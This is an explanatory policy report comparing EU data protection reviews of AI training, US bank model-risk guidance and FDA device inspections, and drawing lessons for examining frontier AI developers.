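Several authorities investigated the Grok images at the same time. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Digital Watch's *Ireland's DPC opens data privacy probe into X's Grok*. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened one in early February, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok's Sexualised AI Deepfakes*.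 The public could see the images and knew who was in them. If a model gave one user good advice on growing a virus, journalists would have no comparable evidence to find.

### How the EDPB's 2024 opinion set the questions

In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta to pause its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta agreed. In August, the DPC went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop. But European authorities had not agreed on how the GDPR applies to training, so in September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. The board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

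The DPC's first question was when a trained model counts as anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer might argue that its finished model is outside an authority's jurisdiction. The board replied that authorities must judge each model separately. The developer must show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. Suitable evidence includes tests of whether the model repeats its training data or is vulnerable to known extraction attacks.

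The board also addressed "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent. The company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people whose data it uses. Opt-outs, clear notices and filters can help the company meet the last requirement.

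Finally, the DPC asked what happens if a company trained a model on data it had no right to use. The board concluded that an authority could fine the company, restrict how it uses the data or order it to delete some. If nothing milder would work, and the order was proportionate, the authority could require the company to delete the model, which is a serious threat to a developer that has spent heavily on training.

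The DPC's later reviews closely follow this list. Meta gave users longer notice, improved its objection form, and added filters for its training data and the model's output before it resumed its plans in 2025. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train on its members' data. After the DPC objected to parts of the plan, LinkedIn used less data from a shorter period, explained the opt-out better, and tried to exclude users under 18. It also filtered out pages likely to contain sensitive information, such as trade union content. The DPC did not approve either company's training, but it asked each for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

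Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72 percent of the supervision unit's decisions involved transparency. Notices are easy to check, and a company can usually rewrite one without changing its product.

The opinion gave authorities a common set of technical and legal questions, and its extraction tests are a narrow form of capability evaluation. But the questions are about personal data that goes into a model or might come out of it, so an authority could answer them all without learning whether the model can break into a computer network.

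### Whether any case examined a dangerous capability

None of the eight cases involved weapons, hacking or loss of control. The Grok inquiry does concern something a model can do, and the harm to the people in the images is serious.

The review of ChatGPT Agent came closest. OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 that it planned to launch the agent, which can do tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant. DPC staff read the company's data protection impact assessment, then asked for a technical demonstration to see the safeguards working. For example, OpenAI had trained the agent to ask the user before taking a significant action.

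This went further than reading a company's procedures, and an examiner interested in loss of control might have started the same way. But the DPC's published recommendations were about explaining the product to users. OpenAI revised a help page and the notices people see when they start using the agent, and launched the agent in the EU in July.

OpenAI had a graver concern about the same product. In the safety document released with ChatGPT Agent, the company treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Assessing biological weapons risk is not the DPC's job, so it was reasonable for the DPC to leave this out. But someone who knew only that a government authority had reviewed the product for months before launch could easily have assumed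 that the review covered its main dangers.

The GDPR could cover some hacking risks, because most computer networks hold personal data and the law requires companies to keep it secure. An authority would probably hear about such a risk only after an attack, from the victim, and it would first ask about the victim's security.

### Inquiries and sweeps that nobody asked for

Defenders of the authorities can reply that complaints do not dictate what the authorities examine. An authority may open an inquiry or contact a company on its own initiative, and it can survey a whole industry in a coordinated sweep. The Irish figures partly support this. The DPC initiated 200 of its 352 supervision engagements with technology companies in 2025, or 57 percent, though those 200 may include follow-ups to earlier discussions as well as new subjects.

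Formal inquiries are much rarer. The DPC calls those it opens without a complaint "own volition" inquiries, which can be misleading because some follow a specific event. Its inquiries into the University of Limerick and the Central Bank of Ireland followed breach reports, and another followed a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory. It opened its latest TikTok inquiry after the company admitted storing some European users' data in China, contrary to what it had told an earlier inquiry. The DPC names no such event for its inquiry into Grok's training, although it had already taken X to court over the same practice.

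Sweeps can find problems that no one has reported. In 2024 and 2025 the DPC reviewed Irish retailers, including supermarkets, and found incomplete privacy policies and faulty records of how they used data. Portugal's 244 inspections far outnumber its fines. European authorities have run one coordinated action a year since 2022, but none has focused on AI models. The subjects have been public bodies' use of cloud services, the position of data protection officers, the right of access, the right to erasure and, in 2026, transparency.

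The best evidence for the defenders' argument comes from late 2026. In November, X confirmed that it had stopped training AI on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on December 4, disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read. Those companies have now promised not to.

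Many of the people who wrote those messages could not have complained, because they would not have known that a friend or colleague was using an agent. The DPC's initiative protected them where a complaint-driven system probably would have failed, but the DPC still chose a subject covered by data protection law. The statement deals with the use of personal data for training, and the DPC's planned further work on agents concerns other data protection issues.

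## How guidance on bank models became a requirement in practice

In Europe, one opinion on AI models soon shaped what data protection authorities asked of Meta and LinkedIn. US banking has a longer record of the same process. From 2011 to 2026, bank examiners worked from legally nonbinding guidance on models, and banks spent heavily to follow it.

### What the 2011 guidance contained

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and estimate how much capital they need. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is a Supervision and Regulation letter known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Fed developed it with the OCC, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

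The agencies defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be an expert's opinions, as long as the output was a number. A formula that forecasts loan losses fits this definition easily, but a chatbot that drafts letters to customers does not, because its output is text.

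They were worried about two kinds of failure. A model can simply be wrong, or a bank can misuse a sound one, for instance by applying a formula that works well for mortgages to credit cards. To catch both, they divided validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design and the evidence for its methods and variables, and compare them with published research and sound industry practice.
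- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that the bank is using the model as intended, and whether new products, customers or market conditions mean that it needs changing.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Staff compare the model's output with what actually happened. One method is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the modelers left out when they built the model.

The principle behind all three was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. The agencies wrote that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A junior analyst might be competent enough to find a serious error in a model, but if her boss's bonus depends on that model, she lacks the incentive to report the error and the influence to get it fixed.

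### From an examiner's question to a bank's budget

SR 11-7 carried no penalties, but it said that banks "should ensure" that their policies were consistent with its principles and "supervisory expectations". An examiner could request documents on most of those expectations.

An examiner might first ask for a list of models, because banks were supposed to keep an inventory of those in use, in development or recently retired. A bank without one had to decide what counted as a model and then search every department for models. Next the examiner could ask for validation reports on the most important models. Validators were generally not supposed to have built the model or to use it, so the bank needed a separate team or outside consultants. Developers also had to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. The agencies wanted banks to review every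 model at least once a year, which made compliance a recurring cost.

Law firms that advise banks describe much the same result. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says the guidance led banks to spend substantially on regular validation, documentation and new organizational structures. Davis Polk wrote that examiners "long treated" SR 11-7 as if it had the force of law.

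A bank could have refused to add the missing validation, but the examiner could then have called the omission an unsafe practice and recorded a finding, which might have affected the bank's confidential rating. Hiring a few validators was easier than arguing with the examiner. The standard could also rise without anyone rewriting the guidance. Reviewers were supposed to compare models with "sound industry practice", so as more banks built large validation teams, a small team looked increasingly inadequate.

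Practice drifted from the text on annual validation. The 2011 letter called for a yearly review of whether each model was working and whether its existing validation was sufficient, which could be a fairly short check. Many people came to believe that small banks had to repeat the full validation every year. The OCC corrected them in a 2025 bulletin, writing that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation by community banks (quoted in the OCC's *Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, examiners would no longer criticize a community bank solely for how often it validated its models, provided that its approach suited its risks. Examiners may not deserve all the blame for the misunderstanding, since cautious compliance departments and consultants also had reasons to prefer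 the stricter reading.

### The 2021 rule on the role of guidance

Banks and their lawyers objected to this use of guidance well before 2021. Another law firm, Hunton, accused the agencies in *If It Walks Like a Duck* of issuing regulations "masquerading as 'guidance'". If the agencies had proposed SR 11-7 as a regulation, they would normally have had to publish a draft and consider public comments.

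They would also have had to send it to Congress, which can overturn new federal rules under the Congressional Review Act. Two senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the act also covers guidance. The GAO concluded that the act covered guidance on risky corporate loans, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), and SR 11-7, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7* (2019). The Fed had told the GAO that its letters were not binding. The GAO accepted this about SR 11-7 but still considered it a rule under the act, because it had a "substantial impact" on how banks ran their business. The Fed had not submitted SR 11-7 to Congress, but the letter stayed in use for more than six years after the opinion.

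In 2018 the agencies jointly stated that guidance does not have the force of law, and in 2021 they turned that statement into a regulation that binds them. Under the rule, examiners may not criticize a bank for failing to comply with guidance, and the agencies may not bring an enforcement action on that ground. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice and criticize a practice that is unsafe or illegal.

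If a bank never compared its loss forecasts with its losses, examiners could still issue a finding after the rule. The rule changed only the reason they had to give, which was now that the omission was unsafe rather than that it violated SR 11-7. Examiners could keep asking for the same inventory and validation reports. The OCC's correction about annual validation came four years after the rule, which suggests the rule alone did not change banks' habits much.

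### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, revised guidance that does not cover generative AI. It keeps the three parts of validation but describes them in less detail, and it changes much else.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
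| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that applies theory to turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules do not count |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither build nor use the model | The rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
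| Result of not following it | Not stated | No supervisory criticism, unless the bank breaks the law or its practices are unsafe |

The size threshold was previously $1 billion, according to Orrick. The new guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk, which had helped examiners and banks interpret the 2011 text.

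The guidance excludes generative AI. A large bank that approves loans with a conventional statistical formula therefore has several pages of advice on how to validate it, but if the bank uses an AI agent to make the same decision, it has only a footnote. In that footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave the choice of controls to the bank's own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to resolve many of their concerns about AI themselves.

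The agencies promised to fill the gap by asking the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have published that request as of early December 2026.

### Examiners ask about AI anyway

Examiners from the OCC and the Fed began asking about AI in routine examinations before the request. They had started by June, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The article relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that AI came up in every bank examination.

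Examiners asked banks to map where they used AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. They asked whether an AI tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, and how banks made sure that vendors and their subcontractors met the banks' own security standards. They also asked whether a bank had a "kill switch" to shut a system down, and who had the authority to use it. The three people described this as information gathering and said regulators were not yet telling banks what to do.

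When an examiner asks whether a bank has a kill switch, the bank's managers learn what the examiner considers important and can expect the same question at the next examination. Although no rule requires a switch and the question is not a criticism, many managers would probably rather build one than explain a second time why they don't have one. There is no public count of banks that have reacted this way, but SR 11-7 gained its influence through similar requests.

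In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. The same month, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

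The OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. The title comes from a recent executive order, and "super intelligence" here means AI, including systems already in everyday use. The framework groups sixteen topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It advises examiners to look at what could go wrong rather than at how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments, for example, may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, and disclosed that it had used AI to help write it.

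The framework also adapts ideas from SR 26-2, the April guidance, to systems that SR 26-2 excluded. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, and a vendor may update a model without the bank doing anything. Examiners may therefore consider whether the bank tests such a model more often, or more independently, than it would test a fixed formula.

Formally, none of this binds banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no expectations for them, but adds that it shows them what examiners may consider. A compliance officer could easily use it as a checklist. For instance, the OCC states that banks do not have to define a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning a limit on how much AI risk they will accept. Yet according to Morrison Foerster, the framework mentions that a bank's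 board may set one. If examiners start asking to see that limit, many banks will probably write one.

### What leveraged lending guidance did to the loan market

The effect of SR 11-7 on the quality of banks' models is hard to measure, partly because examination findings are confidential. Loans are better documented, and economists have used loan records to study similar guidance on leveraged lending.

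Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a buyout. In March 2013 the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC issued guidance urging banks to adopt clear, measurable standards for these loans. The agencies warned that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings (before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) would raise concerns in most industries, but they did not ban such loans. In November 2014 they published answers to banks' questions about how the guidance applied.

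*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) examines how lending changed after the guidance and again after the clarifications, both at banks under different degrees of supervision and at nonbank lenders, such as investment funds, that the guidance did not cover. The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the clarifications. Speculative-grade term loans, a closely related category, followed the same timing and dropped markedly at regulated banks only after November 2014.

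The results suggest that banks respond when supervisors make clear what they want and are close enough to check. If publishing the text had been enough, banks should have changed their lending in 2013, and less closely supervised banks should have changed theirs too. The study cannot completely separate the effect of supervision from that of publication, because the clarifications were also published.

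Kim and colleagues found that some leveraged lending moved to nonbanks. They did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, so the loans were not necessarily worse. But nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their growing leveraged lending. Banks may therefore have kept some of the risk indirectly, while their examiners could see less of it.

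Frontier AI could have a similar problem. If examiners pressed a few large developers to withhold a risky capability, customers might turn to a smaller company below the legal threshold, or to one in another country. The smaller company might even build its product on a large developer's model.

### Validating a frontier model the way a bank would

Suppose a developer has trained a new general-purpose model and wants to know whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's staff decide to use the three parts of bank model validation.

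Validators start with conceptual soundness. At a bank, a validator can ask why a credit formula includes income but not age. The same question has no useful answer for a frontier model, because its billions of numerical settings emerged from training and nobody chose them. The validator can still review what people did choose, such as whether the developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data and whether its test measures the right thing. If the test consists of multiple-choice biology questions, a good validator will object that a high score does not show whether a novice using the model could do the laboratory work. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the Federal Reserve (2026) suggests measures of interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) or comparison with other models. Comparison is least useful for the most capable model, because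 no other model can do everything it can.

Ongoing monitoring works better. The developer can record how often users ask for help with weapons and how often its safeguards stop them, and it can repeat its tests after every update. But banks also check whether anyone is using a model beyond its original purpose, and a general-purpose model has no such limit. Monitoring also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone can then run a copy on their own computers.

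Outcomes analysis is the hardest element to transfer to frontier AI. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 loans, or 200, will default. If the loans default independently, chance alone will usually move the total by less than 30. If 300 default, the bank has good reason to think its model is wrong.

Suppose the AI developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a catastrophe. If the estimate is right, a year without a catastrophe is 99.9 percent likely. If the true risk is ten times higher, such a year is still 99 percent likely, so the developer can learn almost nothing from it about which figure is correct. At a constant risk, the developer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out even the higher figure with 95 percent confidence. A catastrophe would provide evidence, but only after people had been harmed.

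The developer can test smaller predictions. It could forecast how often users will get past its safeguards and compare the forecast with its records. It could also give novices a harmless laboratory task and see whether those who use the model do better than those who don't. Such a trial tests some of the steps between a model's answer and a weapon, but it doesn't measure the chance that someone will attempt all of them.

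When a bank could not use a key validation tool, for example because it lacked data, SR 11-7 said senior managers should know about the model's limitations and compensate for them, perhaps by restricting the model's use (Federal Reserve 2011). An AI developer could likewise limit a new model to vetted users until it had better evidence. This may be the bank guidance's most useful idea for frontier AI, because it does not require anyone to measure the risk precisely.

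The 2026 text, SR 26-2, is riskier to copy because it allows exceptions to the general practice of validating a model before its first use. An "urgent business need" may justify earlier use with extra controls, and an AI developer racing its rivals could claim such a need for almost every release. Effective challenge would also require a developer's safety staff to have both the expertise to find a serious problem and the authority to delay the release.

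### Flexibility and its price

Guidance suits a technology that changes quickly. The agencies wrote SR 11-7 for the models of 2011, and examiners could apply it to new ones for fifteen years without new legislation. The OCC produced its AI framework within seven months of excluding generative AI from SR 26-2. A formal regulation might have taken longer, but the people who described the June examinations worried that even guidance could quickly become outdated.

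The objections are serious, though. When an agency writes guidance that examiners will treat as binding, the public may have no chance to comment, and nobody has to compare the costs with the benefits. Small banks may have paid for yearly validations that the OCC never meant to require. A bank that thinks an examiner is asking too much can appeal or complain, but it still has to work with the same agency afterward.

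Guidance is also easy to withdraw. The OCC rescinded four documents on models in one bulletin in April 2026, without any change in the law. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop their recent limits on supervisory criticism, warning that the limits could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Future officials could drop the limits set through guidance about as quickly as the current ones imposed them. The limits that the OCC and FDIC wrote into a binding rule would take longer to undo.

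The OCC and the state supervisors have now published their examiners' questions, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy because companies and outsiders can at least criticize them. But officials could still withdraw the questions later. For frontier AI, a legislature could put the most important duties in the statute, namely to test a model before using it and to let examiners see the results. Guidance, like the EU's voluntary code of practice, could then describe the tests. Officials could revise the methods as models changed, but they would need the legislature's agreement to stop requiring tests.

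## How inspection manuals decide what is checked at medical device makers

Examiners use an inspection manual to decide what to check when they have only a few days at a company. In February 2026 the FDA replaced the method it had used since 1999 to inspect medical device makers. The old method gave investigators a fixed set of topics and tables for sampling records. The new one lets them choose more of what they check based on risk. The 2021 recall of Philips breathing machines is a useful test of both methods.

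### Four subsystems in a week

The old method was the Quality System Inspection Technique, or QSIT. A quality system is the set of procedures a company uses to design, make and monitor its products. Ruff, Layloff and colleagues (1999), in *Guide to Inspections of Quality Systems*, divided it into seven subsystems and told investigators to concentrate on four. The FDA had picked those four after discussions with the device industry:

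- **Management controls:** whether senior managers provide enough staff and money, and review how well the system works.
- **Design controls:** whether engineers define what a device must do and test that it does it.
- **Corrective and preventive action (CAPA):** whether the company collects complaints and test failures, finds the causes and fixes them.
- **Production and process controls:** whether the factory builds the device as designed.

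Before QSIT, investigators often worked from the bottom up, starting with a fault, such as a rejected batch, and tracing it back through the company. Ruff and colleagues acknowledged that this was good for finding specific problems, but they wanted investigators to work from the top down, reading a company's procedures first and then sampling records to see whether staff followed them.

Investigators had about a day for each subsystem, or roughly a week in all, so they had to leave a lot out. For design controls, they picked a single design project, however many the company had. Ruff and colleagues expected later visits to cover other devices and processes, so that the FDA would eventually see most of the system.

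Two subjects were off limits. Investigators could not read the results of a company's internal audits, supplier audits or management reviews, although they could check that these took place. The FDA feared that companies would stop writing candid audits if investigators could use them to find every weakness. The law also did not allow investigators to inspect a design to decide whether it was safe. If they came across signs that a device was dangerous, they reported those signs to the agency separately.

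Companies could read the guide too, and prepare for an inspection. Investigators might ask employees on a break whether they knew the company's quality policy, for example, so a company could train its staff and put up posters. Investigators would also want to see written procedures for all four subsystems, and a company could write these more easily than it could make sure that people used them.

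### What a clean sample proves

Nobody can read every record in a week, so investigators took samples. Suppose that a share *p* of a factory's production records contains a fault. If an investigator picks *n* records at random from a large pile, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5 percent or less and she still finds no faults, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

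*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

The table compares the results with the numbers in FDA's *Sampling Plans*, which investigators used with QSIT.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean records needed by the formula | Clean records in the FDA's 95 percent table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 35 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 72 |
| 1 percent | 299 | No entry |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | No entry |

The FDA's numbers are higher because they correspond to a 2.5 percent chance of a misleading clean sample, stricter than the formula's 5 percent. But the table stops at a fault rate of 5 percent.

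An investigator who samples 72 records is almost certain to see a faulty one if one record in ten is faulty, but has only a 7 percent chance if one in 1,000 is. For riskier devices, the FDA offered a table with 99 percent confidence, which raises the sample to 107 and the chance of catching the rarer fault to about 10 percent.

The formula does not account for how much harm a fault can do. A misprinted date on one record in 1,000 may not matter, but a ventilator that fails once in 1,000 uses could kill many people, and the investigator would need to review 2,995 records to rule out either. She also has to recognize a fault when she sees it, and she can easily miss a bad judgment about risk on a form that is completely filled in.

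### The 2026 manual

The FDA dropped QSIT on February 2, 2026, because QSIT was tied to a regulation the agency replaced that day. The new manual, Compliance Program 7382.850, has six areas. Four roughly match the old subsystems, and the other two are change control (how a company handles changes to its products and processes) and purchasing from outside suppliers. The FDA divided each area into elements, such as complaint handling or software validation.

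The number of elements an investigator must cover depends on the type of inspection. Model 2, the fuller version, requires at least 22 elements, or 23 for sterile devices. Investigators use it at companies with no inspection history and before the FDA approves a Class III device. Model 1 requires only one element from each of six areas. It applies to most other inspections, including those that follow a complaint. Under both models, investigators also check whether the company has met several other legal duties, such as reporting injuries, and whether it has fixed earlier findings. They should consider adding elements if they find problems.

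FDA investigators choose what to check based on how the device could hurt someone. Before the visit they read injury reports, recalls and complaints, and during it they use the company's own risk analysis. The FDA instructs them to select records based on those risks and their "experience and professional knowledge". Its manual has no sampling tables and no set number of records to review.

This should make rare, severe faults easier to find, because an investigator can go straight to the complaints that mention a death. But she can no longer estimate how common a fault might be among the records she did not read, and the findings depend much more on which investigator does the inspection.

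Model 1 inspections also no longer have to cover corrective and preventive action (CAPA), according to the law firm King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026). CAPA used to be part of both short and full inspections, and it was consistently the requirement that investigators cited most. The firm expects most investigators to still ask about it.

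FDA investigators can now also read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. The new regulation gives them this power, not the manual. Auditors who certify companies to ISO 13485 could already see such records, so many companies are used to sharing them. But *Understanding FDA’s Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) leaves open whether companies will respond by putting less detail in their audits, which would make the audits less useful to the FDA.

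Lawyers have changed their advice to companies accordingly. King & Spalding recommends that the staff who meet investigators be able to explain how the company manages risk, and that everyone know the audits are now open to investigators, so that nobody refuses a request by mistake. Mullen and Baumhardt suggest mock inspections using the new method. They do not consider it a huge departure from QSIT, but King & Spalding calls it a significant change. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Model 2 is still a long checklist while Model 1 leaves most of the choice to the investigator.

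### The Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics makes ventilators and CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeping person's airway open. The company put polyester polyurethane foam inside many of them to reduce noise. In heat and humidity, the foam can break down and release particles and gases into the air the patient breathes. Philips announced a recall on June 14, 2021, and FDA (2021) put the number of devices at more than 15 million.

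That figure comes from a Form 483, the list of findings that an FDA investigator gives a company at the end of an inspection. Investigator Katelyn Staub-Zamperini wrote it after inspecting Philips's plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, that fall. It gives two counts of complaints. By April 2021, Philips had confirmed that 1,254 complaints since 2014 were about crumbling foam, 110 of them from before 2018. A search of all complaints since 2008 for eight words, including "foam", "black" and "airway", found more than 222,000, of which over 175,000 dated from 2008 to 2017. One sentence on the form dates all 222,000 to 2008 to 2017, which contradicts the rest of the form.

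The head of Philips objected that the larger number came from "a very broad search", according to Medtech Insight's *‘A Very Broad Search’*. His objection was reasonable, since many complaints about a breathing machine will contain the word "airway" for other reasons. But the smaller number was too low, because it left out seven of the 17 foam complaints that Philips had counted in a 2018 review.

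The FDA had received some warnings itself. ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported that Philips sent the agency 30 reports specifically describing foam degradation between 2011 and April 2021, along with hundreds about contamination. Philips filed more than 3,700 other reports late. The FDA replied that the contamination could have had other causes and that the foam reports did not describe injuries to patients.

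Staub-Zamperini traced what the company had known, and when:

| Date | What happened | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Philips emailed its supplier about foam breaking down | Emails |
| November 2015 | Another Philips company began replacing ventilator parts because of the foam | Email |
| 2016 | Tests found that the foam degraded, and the supplier confirmed the problem | Test reports and emails |
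| April to June 2018 | Staff opened an inquiry into one family of ventilators, then closed it | A preliminary request that never became a formal CAPA |
| June 2019 | Staff opened a formal CAPA on ventilators and CPAP machines | CAPA file |
| January 2020 | Senior managers discussed the foam, and did so again at later reviews | Management reviews |

Neither the form nor ProPublica's account describes what earlier inspections of the Murrysville plant covered, so they don't show that QSIT caused the FDA to miss the foam. An investigator following the old guide would probably have asked for CAPA files, but the foam had no formal one until more than three and a half years after the first email. From January 2020 she could have learned a lot from the management reviews, but the FDA's policy was not to read them.

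Ruff and colleagues also told investigators to sample raw data, such as complaints, and check whether the company had acted on them. Suppose that at the end of 2017 an investigator had drawn 72 complaints at random from the 175,000 that matched the search. If the 175,000 included all 110 confirmed foam complaints, she would have had about a 4 percent chance of drawing at least one. Her real chance may have been somewhat better, because Philips did not count foam complaints from before 2014. Asking for every complaint that mentioned foam would have worked far better, but she would have needed a reason to look for foam.

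By August 2021 the recall had given Staub-Zamperini that reason. The form lists 21 inspection dates over eleven weeks, about four times as many days as QSIT allowed. She found at least 14 tests and assessments since 2016 that should have led to a proper risk analysis or further action. In 2018, for instance, Philips had rated harm from ventilator foam as unlikely, partly on the grounds that a patient's upper airway would filter out the particles. Many people on ventilators do not have healthy airways, and some breathe through a hole in the neck. The 2018 review was complete and approved, so it would have satisfied an investigator who checked only that a review existed.

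### Inspecting the company or testing the device

Most of Staub-Zamperini's eight findings are about what Philips failed to do with information it already had. She cited the company's own laboratory results and did not rely on any new FDA test of the foam. This is normal, since under the current manual investigators do not routinely collect physical samples. The manual also bars them from listing doubts about a design's safety on a Form 483, so they pass such doubts to the FDA staff who review devices.

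It is unclear whether the foam hurt anyone. The GAO noted that the FDA had received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021, but a report does not prove that the machine caused the death. According to Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026), the FDA had no concerns about the validity of the company's later testing, and extra tests the agency requested in 2023 confirmed the earlier results. Testing of the ventilators was still under way in May 2026. Philips maintains that the machines are unlikely to cause "appreciable harm".

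Philips could be right about that and still have deserved the findings, because in 2018 it had not done the work needed to know. Conversely, a company with excellent procedures can sell a dangerous device if its engineers overlook a hazard, and inspecting the procedures may not reveal the hazard.

### Arguments for and against a checklist

Checklists make inspections more consistent. Since 2017 the law has required the FDA to use uniform processes for inspections in the United States and abroad, except those prompted by a specific concern. With a common list, the agency can compare factories and notice when an investigator has skipped something. Without one, an investigator may concentrate on the subjects she knows best.

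Inspection manuals also help with training. Under the old program, only people trained in QSIT were supposed to do these inspections, according to NSF's *Key FDA Policies, Procedures and Practices Before, During and After Medical Device*. The guide gave them flow charts and six to 15 objectives for each subsystem, so a new investigator did not need experience to know where to begin.

A third argument is that a list protects investigators from pressure. If a company manager insists that internal audits are irrelevant, an investigator using Model 2 can answer that she has to cover them, while under Model 1 she would have to defend her own choice. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the other two arguments, because a company that talks an investigator out of a question rarely leaves a record of it.

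The main argument against checklists is that they change slowly. The FDA used a 1999 guide for more than 26 years, while software became part of many more devices. The guide included software validation, and investigators could go beyond it, but they had about a week to cover four subsystems.

Critics also worry that companies prepare for the list instead of improving their products. The record on CAPA partly contradicts this. Every company knew that investigators would ask about CAPA, yet CAPA problems remained the most common finding. Investigators find more problems where they always look, but if preparation had been enough to satisfy them, the findings should have become rarer. A working CAPA process is hard to fake. Philips had a written procedure and a review board for such cases, and the FDA still found that the company had closed the 2018 inquiry without the formal action it needed.

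The FDA sensibly compromises by using a long fixed list for a company's first inspection and allowing more freedom afterward. The weakness is that after one good inspection, a company may get a much narrower one, even if its products have changed a great deal.

### What a manual for AI developers would list

Examiners of frontier AI developers would need their own list. Going by the FDA's experience, it should include at least these records:

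- **Every model in use or in training, including unreleased ones.** FDA investigators can generally read design records only after a company has made the device or taken a formal step such as applying for approval. A similar limit for AI could put a model that a developer uses only in its own research out of reach.
- **Capability evaluations, with the full transcripts.** A summary may not reveal that the test was too easy or that the testers gave up early.
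- **Reports of safeguards failing, including those that staff closed without action.** The Philips inquiry of 2018 would have been in this pile.
- **Changes since the last evaluation.** These should include new tools and longer reasoning time as well as new training.
- **Security records.** These should cover contractors and anyone else who can reach the model's weights.
- **Minutes of the meetings where managers approved a model.** Examiners should be able to see who objected and what happened next.

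All of these are evidence about the company. The FDA can leave design safety off Form 483 partly because other staff review the riskiest devices before they go on sale. The California and New York laws don't provide for such a review of AI models, so examiners would also have to test the models or have specialists do it.

Sampling would help even less than it does in a factory. To show with 95 percent confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in a million conversations, examiners would need about three million conversations without a failure. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 can matter, because an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting through. Software can search all of a developer's logs, which no investigator could do with paper, but someone still has to choose the search terms. The Philips search returned 222,000 complaints, and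 a narrower one might have missed the early cases.

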